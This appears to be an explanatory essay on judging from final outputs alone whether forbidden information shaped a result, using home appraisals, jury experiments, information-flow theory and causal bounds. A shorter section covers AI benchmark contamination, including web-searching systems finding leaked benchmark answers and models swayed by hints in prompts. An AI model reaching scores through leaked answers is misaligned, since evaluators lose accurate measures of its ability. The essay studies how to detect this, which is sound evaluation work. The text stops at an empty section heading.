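# Detecting whether forbidden inputs influenced an outcome when only final outputs are observable

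## The problem and what a reviewer can see

Many decisions come with a rule about what information they may not rest on. A judge tells jurors to ignore a remark, or a student has to sit an examination without the answer key. A *forbidden input* is any information that such a rule excludes. A reviewer who can read the working papers or question the people involved has a fair chance of finding out whether someone broke the rule. Often, though, the reviewer has only the verdict or the mark. *Output-only review* means judging a process from its final results, without access to its records, reasoning or internal state. Courts and examiners have long faced this problem. It now also arises with AI systems, since anyone can read their answers and test scores but the companies keep most of the material behind them.

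Suppose a couple has agreed to buy a house for $431,000 and has applied for a mortgage. The lender wants an independent valuation, so it hires an appraiser and tells her to value the house without learning the agreed price. She visits the house, compares it with similar ones that sold nearby, and reports a value of $431,000. A reviewer then has to decide whether she followed the instruction. The reviewer knows the agreed price but sees none of her work except the value she reported.

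The reviewer would receive the same report in each of three cases. The appraiser may have arrived at the agreed price without learning it, which is possible because the buyers and the seller had looked at the same neighbourhood sales as she did. The seller's agent may have let the price slip at the front door after she had finished her calculation, so the leak didn't change her figure. Or the agent may have let it slip on her way in, when the comparable sales pointed to about $418,000, and she reached the agreed price by giving a little more weight to the most expensive of them.

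### Exposure, influence and the size of the effect

*Exposure* means that the appraiser had access to the forbidden input, whether or not it affected her output. *Influence* means that her output, or the probability of her giving that output, would have been different without the input. The size of the effect is the size of that difference, which is $13,000 if the leak raised her appraisal from $418,000 to $431,000, and zero if she had already finished before the leak.

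The rule determines which of these a reviewer needs to establish. If the appraiser was told not to learn the price, she breaks that instruction as soon as she hears it. The lender, who wants to know whether the house is worth the loan, cares mostly about whether the price influenced the valuation and by how much. A reviewer can't conclude from a leak alone that the valuation is worthless, or from a reasonable valuation that nothing leaked.

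Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, define influence precisely in order to study how websites use what they learn about visitors. By their definition, an input has an effect on an output if changing the input, while holding the other specified inputs fixed, can change the probability distribution of the output. Computer-security researchers already had a notion called interference, in which a secret input interferes if changing it alone changes what an outsider sees. Tschantz and colleagues prove that the two notions are equivalent, so whether a secret got out is a question of cause and effect.

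A claim about influence therefore depends on the *clean case*, which is how the process would have run without the forbidden input. Once the appraiser has heard the price, nobody can observe the clean case for her appraisal of this house, so the reviewer has to build a substitute for it.

The US mortgage market provides an unusually good example. Appraisers there normally receive the contract price when a buyer applies for a loan, so the instruction in the invented case is stricter than real practice. *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) compares two appraisals of each of 8,533 foreclosed homes, made within six months of each other with no alterations in between. The first appraiser worked for Fannie Mae, which owned the homes, before any contract existed. The second worked for the buyer's lender and had the contract. Appraisers who could not have known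 the contract price matched it exactly in 3.0% of cases, and those who knew it did so in 19.2%. The informed valuations were also 4.2% higher on average.

Even this clean case needed a correction for local prices, which rose by 1.6% on average between the two visits. Without it, the gap would have been 5.7%. Appraisers also often disagree for innocent reasons. The two put the same unaltered house in the same condition category only 55.9% of the time. For any single house, the difference between the two valuations could be due to such disagreement, so only the average over thousands of houses suggests that the contract price influenced the valuations.

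A reviewer with the working papers could look for the mechanism behind any bias. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias*, trace most of the bias to the weights appraisers give to the comparable sales they have selected. A reviewer who sees only the final number can't examine those weights, but can still run two kinds of check on the number.

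A *magnitude check* asks whether an output lies outside the range expected without the forbidden input. The appraiser's $431,000 would almost certainly pass. Of the valuations Fannie Mae obtained before a contract existed, 60.6% fell within ten percent of the eventual price, so a shift of $13,000, about three percent, does not stand out from ordinary variation. A *pattern check* asks whether outputs match the forbidden input, or one another, in a way that is unlikely without it. The exact match in this case should draw the reviewer's attention, but how much it should count depends on how often honest appraisers and informed appraisers each produce one. A valuation that does not match may still have been influenced, since most of the informed appraisers in the Fannie Mae data came in above the contract price rather than exactly on it.

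Permitted information can make the results of both checks harder to interpret. A *proxy* is a permitted input that carries some of the same information as the forbidden one. If the asking price was on a public website, the appraiser may have read it without breaking any rule and learned from it most of what she could have learned from the agreed price. In the Fannie Mae figures, influence may also have run from the appraisal to the price. The company used the first appraisal in marketing the house, so that appraisal could have affected the asking price and, through it, the contract price. This may explain some of the 3.0% of matches.

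### Three positions of the reviewer

With a single output, the reviewer can run a magnitude check and a pattern check, both of which depend on outside knowledge of how honest appraisals behave. With a record of many outputs, the reviewer can also check frequencies. Matching the agreed price in six reports out of two hundred is normal for appraisers who don't know it, but matching it in ninety needs an explanation. If the reviewer can also choose the inputs and request new outputs, they can supply the forbidden input in some trials, withhold it in others and compare the results. The trials without it show, exactly or approximately, what the output would be without its influence.

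Tschantz and colleagues similarly classify analysts who cannot look inside a system by how much control they have. They call it monitoring when the analyst only watches, experimenting when the analyst controls some of the inputs, and testing when the analyst has total control, including the ability to return the system to its starting state before each trial.

A reviewer with a file of old appraisals is monitoring, so he did not decide which appraisers learned the price. If agents mostly revealed it for ordinary houses on uniform streets, where any competent appraiser would come close anyway, a high rate of matches after leaks would be partly due to how easy those houses are to appraise.

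An experimenter avoids this problem by deciding at random who hears the price, but still has to tell an effect from ordinary variation. Tschantz and colleagues describe how Guha and colleagues did this in a study of Google's advertising, posing twice as one kind of visitor and once as another. The difference between the ads shown to the two identical visitors gave a baseline for ordinary variation, and only a larger difference counted as an effect of the visitor's profile. Repetition makes a mistaken finding less likely but doesn't rule it out. Tschantz and colleagues prove that when an analyst cannot reset the system, any method that ever reports influence can produce false positives.

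An appraiser who has heard a price cannot be tested again as if he hadn't, so the reviewer has to send different appraisers and compare groups. An AI system can be much easier to test. If it stays unchanged and keeps no memory between conversations, the reviewer can ask it the same question in a new conversation as often as he likes.

### The same problem in AI systems

A *language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues a text one word or word fragment (a *token*) at a time, based on the probability it computes for each possible next token. Developers adjust the model's millions or billions of internal numbers, its *parameters*, until it predicts well on its *training data*, a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The *training cutoff* is the date after which nothing was added to that collection. The *prompt* is the text a user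 gives the model to answer or continue. Researchers compare models by publishing their scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Most models choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a forbidden input's influence may appear only as a change in how often a given answer appears.

On a benchmark, the forbidden input is usually the answer key or the questions themselves, seen in advance. *Contamination* means that either one was in the model's training data or was available for the model to look up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that this can happen by accident because the answers to some tests are online and the training data includes much of the web. The model may then recall an answer that it was supposed to work out. A training cutoff helps rule this out, because a question written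 after that date cannot have been in the data. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives a cutoff of May 2025 for public web data but no date for the other sources it lists, which include data from users who agreed to its use and text generated inside the company.

Including test questions in a model's training data can raise its score substantially or have no detectable effect. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained small models from scratch, adding some benchmark questions to the training data and holding others back. A model with 774 million parameters answered 49.2% of the held-back questions correctly and 64.8% of those that appeared four times in its training data. But the gain depended on how much other text the training data contained. For a model with 124 million parameters, repeating questions twelve times raised accuracy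 by 18 percentage points when the training data ran to about 40 tokens per parameter. With the same number of repetitions at about 300 tokens per parameter, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

Knowing that a model saw the test is thus a poor guide to how far its score is off. In a later replication with a larger model, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025, *Train Once, Answer All*) measured a gain of about one point from four repetitions and 19 points from 144. Singh (2026, *LeakScale*) measured the size of the effect more directly. He wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one from the task itself. He then trained two versions of each model on the answers to opposite halves of the set, so that for every task one version had seen the answer and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 points. The versions without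 the answer scored about 25%, the same as guessing, and even the largest gain brought accuracy only to 35.67%, although training had presented each answer 32 times in each of two formats.

Pattern checks have a weakness here as well, because a model can reproduce a text word for word without having been trained on that exact text. Bordt and Pawelczyk report a model that completed 74.4% of a set of test sequences verbatim, although none of them had appeared verbatim in its training data. Their experiment altered about 1.1 billion tokens of that data, so the rate doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary models.

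A model can also find the answer during the test. Many current systems search the web before they reply, and a benchmark's questions may be online with their answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined one such system on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, the benchmark with the most leakage, the system found the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. For most of those questions, its accuracy was 97.5%. Where its searches had returned benchmark-related addresses but no leaked question or answer, its accuracy was still 84.4%. If the two sets of questions were about equally hard, as Wang and colleagues assume, the system would have answered most of the leaked ones correctly anyway. They estimate that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%.

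Anthropic's corrections to its own results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require web searching, show the difference between exposure and influence more clearly. An improved detector flagged eleven answers as reached by unintended routes in a set-up where one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 delegates the searching to others. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the eleven questions, and the system got eight of them right again. The exposure therefore influenced perhaps three of the eleven results, though a single rerun of a partly random system can't settle this, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the set-up with a single copy, the detector flagged three answers. Anthropic marked all three wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The two corrections are the same size, but the second rests on the assumption that every exposed answer would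 otherwise have been wrong. Anthropic could make both corrections because it could look at how the system had reached its answers, which someone who reads only the published percentage cannot do.

The last of the AI versions is a hint in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports tests on multiple-choice questions with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model should answer from the question alone, so the professor's supposed opinion is the forbidden input, and exposure is certain because the line is in the prompt. The clean case is easy to produce, since the researchers can ask the same model the same question without the line. They count a case as influence when the hint changes the answer, and as no influence when the hint names the answer the model gives anyway, as with the appraiser who hears the price after finishing her calculation.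 This method may miss some influence, because a hint that agrees with the model could still make it more likely to give that answer, and comparing single answers would not show this.

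## What outputs can prove in principle

Much of the theory behind output-only review comes from computer security. Military computers had to serve users with different clearances, and their designers wanted an exact definition of what it means for no secret to leak. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined *noninterference*, which requires that deleting every command from high-clearance users change nothing that low-clearance users see.

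For a reviewer, the secret is the forbidden input, and the user with low clearance is whoever reads the output. A process has noninterference if changing only the forbidden input never changes the visible output. Formally, q(a, s1) = q(a, s2) for all permitted inputs a and every pair of forbidden values s1 and s2, where q(a, s) is the output. If the process is partly random, Tschantz and colleagues require the probability distributions of the outputs to be equal, rather than the outputs themselves. The standard is strict enough that an appraiser who would ignore an agreed price of $431,000 but be swayed by one of $460,000 fails it, even if nobody ever quotes her the higher figure.

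### Why a single run cannot break the rule

A supervisor can check some rules one run at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. A log of a single run can prove that the program broke this rule. Noninterference can't be checked this way, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system would have done in another. Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule, which applies to the whole set of a system's possible runs, a *hyperproperty*.

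Suppose a program holds a secret bit, either 0 or 1. Each time it runs, it outputs 0, 1, or the secret bit, and nobody has specified how it chooses among the three. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A second program always outputs the secret bit. If the secret is 1 and the reviewer sees a 1, either program could have produced it. Every run of the second program is also a possible run of the first, so no single run of the second can prove that it came from the program that always leaks the secret.

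When a program is supposed to look deterministic from outside, two runs can prove a breach if they look the same to an outsider at the start but produce different visible outputs. Engineers who have the code therefore combine the program with a copy of itself, let the two copies hold different secrets, and try to prove that the visible outputs always agree.

When the same inputs can produce different outputs, even a pair of runs is not enough. Clarkson and Schneider prove that for a large class of rules about which outputs are *possible*, no finite number of runs can demonstrate a breach, since an unseen run might supply the missing match. A reviewer who has seen only 1s while the secret was 1 can't rule out a 0 on the next run. For such systems, the reviewer has to look at how often each output appears.

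### Two impossibility proofs

When a process has a memory, the reviewer may never get two runs that differ only in the forbidden input. Suppose an appraiser values a house at $418,000, then hears that the agreed price is $431,000, and reports $431,000 after a second look. Her two valuations are parts of one long run, not separate runs with and without the price, so they differ in timing as well as in what she knew.

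Tschantz and colleagues base their first theorem on this difficulty. For any system on which a method reports influence, one can construct a playback system that produces the same outputs in order, moving to the next after each input, whatever the input is. The playback system ignores the content of its inputs, so it has noninterference by construction. But the reviewer sees the same outputs as before, so the method must wrongly report influence. In the appraisal example, the playback system corresponds to a colleague who would have added $13,000 on any second visit, with or without a leak.

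Theorem 2 concerns the opposite verdict, that a system is free of influence. For any system that a method clears, one can construct another that behaves identically on the inputs the reviewer supplied but would have given a different output if the first forbidden input had been different. The method must clear this second system too, although the forbidden input can affect it. If the reviewer tried only $431,000, the appraiser who would give way only to a price of $460,000 is such a system. The construction requires only two possible forbidden inputs and two possible outputs.

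The proofs hold even if the system is fully deterministic and the reviewer can see every input and output, so more thorough monitoring would not help. The proofs depend on the reviewer being unable to look inside the system or return it to its starting state.

These theorems show that a method can be wrong, but not how often it will be. A reviewer may have good reason to think that few systems just happen to play back a suspicious list of outputs, but that reason has to come from something other than the outputs.

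If the reviewer can reset a deterministic system, the first theorem no longer applies. He runs the system, restores its starting state, and runs it again with only the forbidden input changed. A playback system would give the same output both times. If the outputs differ, the two runs prove that the forbidden input caused the difference.

Resetting the system is much less helpful for proving that a forbidden input had no influence. Two matching outputs rule out influence only for the pair of inputs the reviewer tried. If the system takes one input from a short list, the reviewer can try them all, but a system that responds to sequences of any length has infinitely many cases. Resetting also doesn't remove randomness, so a language model may still answer the same question differently in a new conversation.

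What outputs can prove also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Tschantz and colleagues wanted to know whether Google used information about visitors to choose advertisements, but they couldn't see what advertisers were sending to Google in the meantime. They therefore treated Google and its advertisers as one system, which made the unseen messages internal but the conclusion less specific. If a visitor's profile affects the ads, Google may have used it directly or passed it to an advertiser who then changed the instructions. Similarly, a reviewer might establish that an agreed price affected an appraisal firm's report without learning whether the appraiser or her supervisor was responsible.

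### Testing for influence with groups

Certainty is unavailable in most real cases, so Tschantz and colleagues turn to statistics. Their Theorem 3 shows that interference is equivalent to causal effect. The proof translates a system into a structural equation model, a causal model in which an equation computes each variable from others. Setting an input by hand replaces that input's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. A system has interference exactly when, for some fixed sequence of permitted inputs, switching the forbidden inputs from one set of constants to another changes the probability distribution of the visible outputs. A statistical test for a causal effect is therefore also a test for forbidden influence.

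They explain the logic with a drug and a group of mice. Each mouse is one of four kinds: it will live either way, die either way, die only if treated, or live only if treated. The experimenter sees each mouse in only one condition, so she can't tell which kind it is. Suppose she treats five of ten mice, chosen at random, and all five die while the other five live. If the drug does nothing, five mice were going to die anyway and the draw put all of them in the treated group. There are 252 ways to choose five mice from ten, so the chance of that draw is 1 in 252.

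A *permutation test* extends this reasoning to less clear-cut results. Suppose a lender sends eight appraisers to the same house and randomly picks four to hear the agreed price of $431,000. In thousands of dollars, those four report 431, 431, 428 and 424, an average of 428.5. The others report 425, 420, 418 and 415, an average of 419.5. The averages differ by 9.

If hearing the price makes no difference, each appraiser would have reported the same figure in either group, and the grouping of figures depended only on the drawing of lots. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose four appraisers from eight. The reviewer calculates the gap for each and counts those that reach 9. Only two do: the actual grouping, and the one that swaps the 424 and the 425, which has a gap of 9.5. So if the price has no influence, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one is 2/70, or about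 2.9%. Statisticians call this probability a *p-value*, and many treat anything below 5% as significant.

The reviewer should choose the measure, and the direction of the gap that counts as a sign of influence, before seeing the reports. If he would also have counted a gap of 9 in the other direction, four groupings would qualify instead of two, and the p-value would be 5.7%. Trying several measures and keeping the one with the lowest p-value is a worse form of the same mistake.

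The calculation depends on the lots being the only systematic difference between the groups. If the informed appraisers also visit the house in better weather, the test can't distinguish the effect of the weather from that of the price. The number of participants also limits how small the p-value can be. With eight appraisers in two equal groups, it can't fall below 1/70, about 1.4%. Tschantz and colleagues point out that the study by Guha and colleagues compared only three browsers at a time, so its p-value couldn't fall below about 17%.

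A test's *false positive rate* is how often it reports influence from the forbidden input when there is none, and its *power* is how often it reports influence when there is some. An experiment on Google's advertising by Tschantz and colleagues gives an idea of both. In each of twenty runs, they started ten fresh browsers, had five chosen at random visit car websites while the others waited, and then collected the ads each browser received on a news site.

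A permutation test that counted ads containing words such as "audi" or "vehicle" found a significant difference in 18 of the 20 runs. Another that recorded only whether each browser had received any such ad found no significant difference in any run. Both tests used the same ads, so the second failed because it lacked power. A reviewer who had run only the second test might easily have concluded that Google ignored the browsing.

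The more familiar chi-squared test produced a significant result in all 20 runs. But when Tschantz and colleagues repeated the experiment with no browser visiting the car websites, it produced 12 significant results, while each permutation test produced one. The chi-squared test treats every ad as independent evidence, but ads shown to the same browser tend to be related. A reviewer would make the same mistake by counting fifty valuations from one informed appraiser as if they came from fifty appraisers.

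Even a well-designed permutation test can only provide evidence against noninterference. A high p-value may mean that the forbidden input had no influence, or that the test had too few participants or measured the wrong thing. Tschantz and colleagues argue that supporting a claim of no influence would require a theory of how the system works.

### From the group to one decision

If the lender concludes from the eight appraisals that the price had an effect, he still doesn't know which of the four informed appraisers it influenced. Similarly, a defendant whose jury heard something it should not have can learn from an experiment whether such information influences juries in general, but not whether it influenced his own conviction.

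Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how much an experiment can show about the *probability of necessity*, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain input, given that both occurred. For a defendant convicted by a jury that heard barred evidence, it is the probability that the jury would have acquitted him if it had not heard that evidence.

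Suppose researchers present the same trial to a large number of mock juries and choose at random which of them hear a confession that the judge has barred. Of the juries that hear it, 60% convict, and of the rest, 40% do. (Real experiments of this kind exist, but these figures are invented.) Like the mice, the juries come in four kinds, and the two percentages don't determine how many there are of each. Here are two mixtures that would both produce them, per 100 juries:

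| What the jury would do | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Convict either way | 40 | 0 |
| Acquit either way | 40 | 0 |
| Convict only if it hears the confession | 20 | 60 |
| Convict only if it does not hear the confession | 0 | 40 |

In mixture A, 60 juries convict after hearing the confession, and 20 of them would have acquitted without it, so the probability of necessity is one third. In mixture B, all 60 would have acquitted without it, so the probability is 1. The results fit both mixtures equally well. A larger experiment would measure the 60% and the 40% more precisely, but the probability of necessity could still be anywhere from one third to 1.

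Tian and Pearl give the general formula. Write P(y|x) for the probability of the outcome with the input and P(y|x′) for its probability without. If the input is as good as randomly assigned, the probability of necessity is

at least max(0, [P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x)), and

at most min(1, P(not y|x′) / P(y|x)).

These bounds are *sharp*, which means that nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions.

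One such assumption is *monotonicity*, which here means that hearing the confession never turns a conviction into an acquittal. It rules out the juries in the bottom row of the table, so only mixture A remains and the probability of necessity is exactly one third. This is the lower bound, as it always is under monotonicity. The defendant could already claim at least one third without the assumption, and if he accepts it, he can no longer argue for a higher probability.

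Whether monotonicity is reasonable depends on the case. A confession might turn some jurors against the prosecution if they suspect that the police forced it out of the defendant, even though most people would expect it to push a jury towards conviction. The experiment alone can't show whether monotonicity holds. Tian and Pearl offer a partial check for when the reviewer also has ordinary records from the same population. Under monotonicity, the overall rate of the outcome in those records must lie between the two experimental rates. A rate outside that range refutes monotonicity, which could still be false if the rate falls inside it.

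The lower bound exceeds one half when the outcome is more than twice as likely with the input as without it. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this doubling as a criterion of legal responsibility. They regard it as a conservative reading of "more probable than not", provided that the exposed and unexposed groups don't differ in any other way. In the jury example the ratio is only 1.5, and neither the defendant nor the prosecution can show from these figures whether the confession was probably necessary.

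How informative the bounds are depends heavily on how common the outcome is without the forbidden input. If 90% of juries convict with the confession and 80% without it, the probability of necessity lies between 11% and 22%. Only 20 juries in 100 would acquit without the confession, so it can't have been necessary for more than 20 of the 90 convictions. The lower bound can be much higher when the outcome is rare without the forbidden input. In the Fannie Mae data, Eriksen and colleagues found exact matches in 19.2% of appraisals made with knowledge of the contract price and 3.0% of those made without it. If knowledge of the price were as good as randomly assigned, at least 84% of the informed matches would not have occurred without it. That assumption is generous because the informed and uninformed appraisers worked for different clients. Still, the example shows why an exact match is much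 more useful evidence than an ordinary-looking valuation.

### Narrowing the range

The reviewer can sometimes narrow the range by sorting cases by other measured features, called covariates. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives these narrower bounds. Suppose half the mock juries had seen a trial with strong evidence and half had seen one with weak evidence. With strong evidence, 90% convicted after hearing the confession and 80% without it. With weak evidence, 30% convicted after hearing it and none without it. The overall rates are still 60% and 40%. But a jury that convicted on the weak evidence certainly needed the confession, and the probability that one that convicted on the strong evidence needed it is at most 22%. Averaged over all the convicting juries that heard the confession, the range shrinks from between 33% and 100% to between 33% and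 42%.

*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that knowing part of the causal structure can help in a similar way. Other work covers inputs and outcomes with more than two values, which matters for outputs such as prison sentences or valuations. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for these cases, and Shu and Li (2026) prove in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that closed-form bounds for them are sharp.

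All the jury calculations assume random assignment. In real trials, a barred confession may reach juries more often when the case is already going badly for the defendant. Tian and Pearl show that records of such trials, on their own, leave the probability of necessity anywhere between 0 and 1, even under monotonicity. An experiment on its own is equally uninformative if the person in question received the input in a different way from the participants.

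Combining experimental and observational data can prove much more than an experiment alone. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over the death of a Mr. A, who chose to take a certain drug. In an experiment, 1.6% of patients assigned the drug died, against 1.4% of those assigned no drug. If Mr. A were like the participants, those rates would show only that the probability he would have lived without the drug was at least 12.5%. But records of patients who decided for themselves, half of whom took the drug, show deaths among 0.2% of the takers and 2.8% of the others. The deaths among the others therefore amount to 1.4% of all patients, which is also the share the experiment shows would die if nobody took the drug. This means that everyone who died after taking the drug, including Mr. A, would have lived without it. Tian and Pearl say they contrived the numbers to show how useful the bounds can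 be. With realistic figures, the combined data would usually give a range for the probability.

The probability of necessity also assumes there is a fact about what this jury, or this patient, would have done otherwise. Tian and Pearl treat the outcome as fixed by the input together with background conditions that stay the same, and they name quantum mechanics as the standard case where this assumption fails. A language model that chooses its words at random raises a milder form of the problem. If someone can rerun the model with the same random draws but without the forbidden input, the rerun shows what it would have answered. Otherwise, a reviewer can at most estimate how much the forbidden input raised the probability of the model's answer.

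## How large or how odd an output must be

An output is evidence that a forbidden input influenced the outcome only if the output is more probable with that input than without it. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second, so a ratio of 20 means the output is twenty times as probable if the forbidden input played a part. If the ratio is 1, the reviewer learns nothing from the output, however strange it looks.

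The likelihood ratio doesn't measure how probable it is that someone broke the rule. To work that out, the reviewer also needs a *prior*, the probability he would have given to a breach before seeing the output. *Probability and evidence* (Mortera and Dawid, 2008) gives the rule for combining the two: posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Mortera and Dawid note that courts often ask forensic experts for the likelihood ratio alone and leave the prior to whoever decides the case, since jurors may reasonably have different priors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, likelihood ratios are now a common measure of trial evidence, though many legal theorists and philosophers object to putting probabilities on legal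 proof.

### The exact match

Suppose honest valuations of a house follow a bell curve with an average of $300,000 and a standard deviation of $15,000, so about two thirds lie within $15,000 of the average. Appraisers round to the nearest thousand. The agreed price is $310,000, and the appraiser reports exactly that.

Her figure is $10,000 above the average, or 0.67 standard deviations. About a quarter of honest valuations would be at least as high, so her figure easily passes a magnitude check.

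For the pattern check, the reviewer needs the probability that an honest valuation rounds to exactly $310,000. This is the area under the bell curve between $309,500 and $310,500, or about 2.1%. Suppose an appraiser who has heard the price reports that exact figure half the time. The likelihood ratio is then 50 divided by 2.1, or about 23.

If the reviewer gave a leak a 10% chance beforehand, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 2.6:1, and the probability to about 72%. If he started at 1%, the probability rises only to about 19%. Two reviewers can therefore disagree about whether a leak is likely after reading the same report, without either making an arithmetic mistake. Both figures are the probability that the appraiser heard the price. The probability that it changed her valuation is slightly lower, because she might have arrived at $310,000 anyway.

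Half is a high estimate for the share of informed appraisers who match the price. Eriksen and colleagues found 19.2%, which lowers the likelihood ratio to 9, so a 10% prior becomes a 50% posterior. Using their 3.0% for uninformed appraisers as well lowers the ratio to 6.4 and the posterior to about 42%.

A valuation that doesn't match the price is weak evidence against influence. In the invented example, its likelihood ratio is about 0.5, which lowers a 10% prior to about 5%. The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the valuation is above or below the price. Calem, Lambie-Hanson and colleagues (2018), in *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals*, found that fewer than 10% of ordinary mortgage appraisals, which are done by appraisers who know the price, came in below it. In the Fannie Mae data, more of the uninformed valuations fell below the price than above it. The samples differ,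 but together they suggest that a valuation below the price is about five times as probable from an appraiser who doesn't know the price.

Calem and colleagues found that about 30% of the appraisals they studied exactly equalled the contract price. If 3% would have matched even when the appraiser didn't know the price, roughly one match in ten would have occurred anyway. No one can tell which ones, so Calem and colleagues treat every exact match as a loss of information about the house's value.

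### What the reviewer has to assume

The figure of 23 depends on what the reviewer believes about honest appraisers. The table varies those beliefs while keeping the agreed price at $310,000 and the chance of a match after a leak at one half.

| Average honest valuation | Standard deviation | Rounding | Chance of an honest match | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a leak, from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
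| $300,000 | $15,000 | $1,000 | 2.1% | 23 | 72% |
| $300,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | 1.1% | 46 | 84% |
| $300,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | 2.4% | 21 | 70% |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $1,000 | 1.3% | 40 | 82% |
| $310,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | 8.0% | 6.3 | 41% |
| $300,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | 21% | 2.4 | 21% |

As the spread of honest appraisals widens, the evidence first weakens and then strengthens. An honest appraiser would rarely reach $310,000 if the spread were very narrow, and if it were very wide, she could have landed on so many other figures that hitting this one would be a coincidence. An honest match is most probable when the standard deviation equals the distance between the average and the price, here $10,000, and even then the ratio is about 21.

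The conditions in the last two rows weaken the evidence much more. If the buyers agreed on a price that the comparable sales support, honest valuations cluster around it and matches are common. If appraisers in the area like to round to the nearest ten thousand, an honest one would report $310,000 about a fifth of the time. A reviewer who considered only the spread would miss both problems. An appraisal that matched a price of $310,437 would be much stronger evidence, because an appraiser who rounds to the nearest thousand would never reach that figure honestly.

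### What a magnitude check misses and what it wrongly flags

To keep its false positive rate at 5%, a magnitude check for high valuations of this house can flag only those above about $324,700. If a leak adds $10,000 to whatever the appraiser would have reported, the check catches it 16% of the time. If the leak adds $3,000, the check catches it 7% of the time, barely more than the false positive rate.

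A forbidden input can also make an output look more normal. An appraiser who would have valued a house at $330,000 on her own might lower her figure after hearing that the contract price was $310,000, and so pass a check she would otherwise have failed. The Fannie Mae data show a similar pattern, with 84.3% of informed valuations falling within ten percent of the contract price, compared with 60.6% of uninformed ones. A reviewer who flagged valuations far from the contract price would have flagged uninformed appraisers more often.

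Many of the outputs that a magnitude check flags were not influenced by forbidden information. Some are mistakes. The two Fannie Mae appraisers disagreed about the number of bedrooms in 8.7% of the houses, and their living-area measurements differed by more than 1% in 59.4%. Others come from skill, as when an examinee far outscores the rest because she is better at the subject.

Permitted information that the reviewer lacks is harder to deal with. Eriksen and colleagues give the example of a swimming pool that the appraiser can see but the researcher's data omit, so the appraiser's estimates are consistently higher and more accurate. *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, by Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, mentions recent renovations that do not appear in permits or other records. A reviewer relying on those records would mistake a more accurate valuation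 for one influenced by forbidden information.

### What more outputs add

Averaging many outputs can reveal shifts too small to detect in any one of them. Suppose leaks add $3,000 to every valuation in a batch, and the reviewer knows what honest valuations of each house would average. If a single valuation has a standard deviation of $15,000, the average error over n independent valuations has a standard deviation of $15,000 divided by the square root of n, or about $1,200 for 155 valuations. The reviewer can then report influence whenever the average is more than about $2,000 too high. Without leaks, this would happen by chance 5% of the time. With the $3,000 shift, it would happen 80% of the time.

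The general formula for the number of valuations is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × standard deviation / shift)²,

where 1.645 sets the one-sided false positive rate at 5% and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. Because the shift is squared, detecting one half as large takes four times as many valuations.

In practice the reviewer rarely knows the honest averages. If he has to estimate them from a comparison group of uninformed appraisers, he needs about 310 valuations in each group. If he takes them from a pricing model that is 1% too low, his figure for every house will be $3,000 too low, and the test will flag an entirely honest batch of appraisers 80% of the time. Collecting more valuations raises this false-positive rate, because it reduces the random errors but not the error in the model.

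A record of many outputs also helps with pattern checks, sometimes much more than with tests of the average. Suppose only one appraiser in ten hears the price, and half of those report it exactly while the rest value the house honestly. The average valuation rises by only about $500, so a reviewer testing the average would need more than 5,000 valuations to detect the leak. But the rate of exact matches rises from 2.1% to about 7%. In 155 valuations, honest appraisers would produce eight or more matches about 2% of the time, while this mixed group would do so roughly 85% of the time. If the same appraisers had instead moved their figures towards the price without matching it exactly, this advantage would disappear and the reviewer would have to test the average.

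### When few cases are tainted

A test with a 5% false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. Suppose a reviewer screens 1,000 cases, 10 of which involve a forbidden input, using a test with 80% power. The test flags 8 of those 10 cases and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applies the same arithmetic to lie-detector tests of government employees. Its example has 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumes a test more accurate than the research gives reason to expect. If the test is set to catch 80% of the spies, 1,606 people fail, of whom 8 are spies. If the threshold for failing is raised so that only 41 people fail, 8 of the 10 spies pass.

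The stricter setting has a likelihood ratio of about 51, more than twice that of the appraiser's exact match. Even so, only 2 of the 41 people it flags are spies, because spies are so rare. A reviewer who picks one striking output from thousands also starts from a low prior, but one who already had a specific reason to suspect a particular appraiser can start from a higher one.

The National Research Council advised that, if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should lead to a detailed investigation and never directly to action against the employee. Doctors can use imperfect screening tests because they often have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive. A reviewer who sees only final outputs may have no second test like that, unless he can obtain new outputs under controlled conditions.

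### When a model has seen only some of the questions

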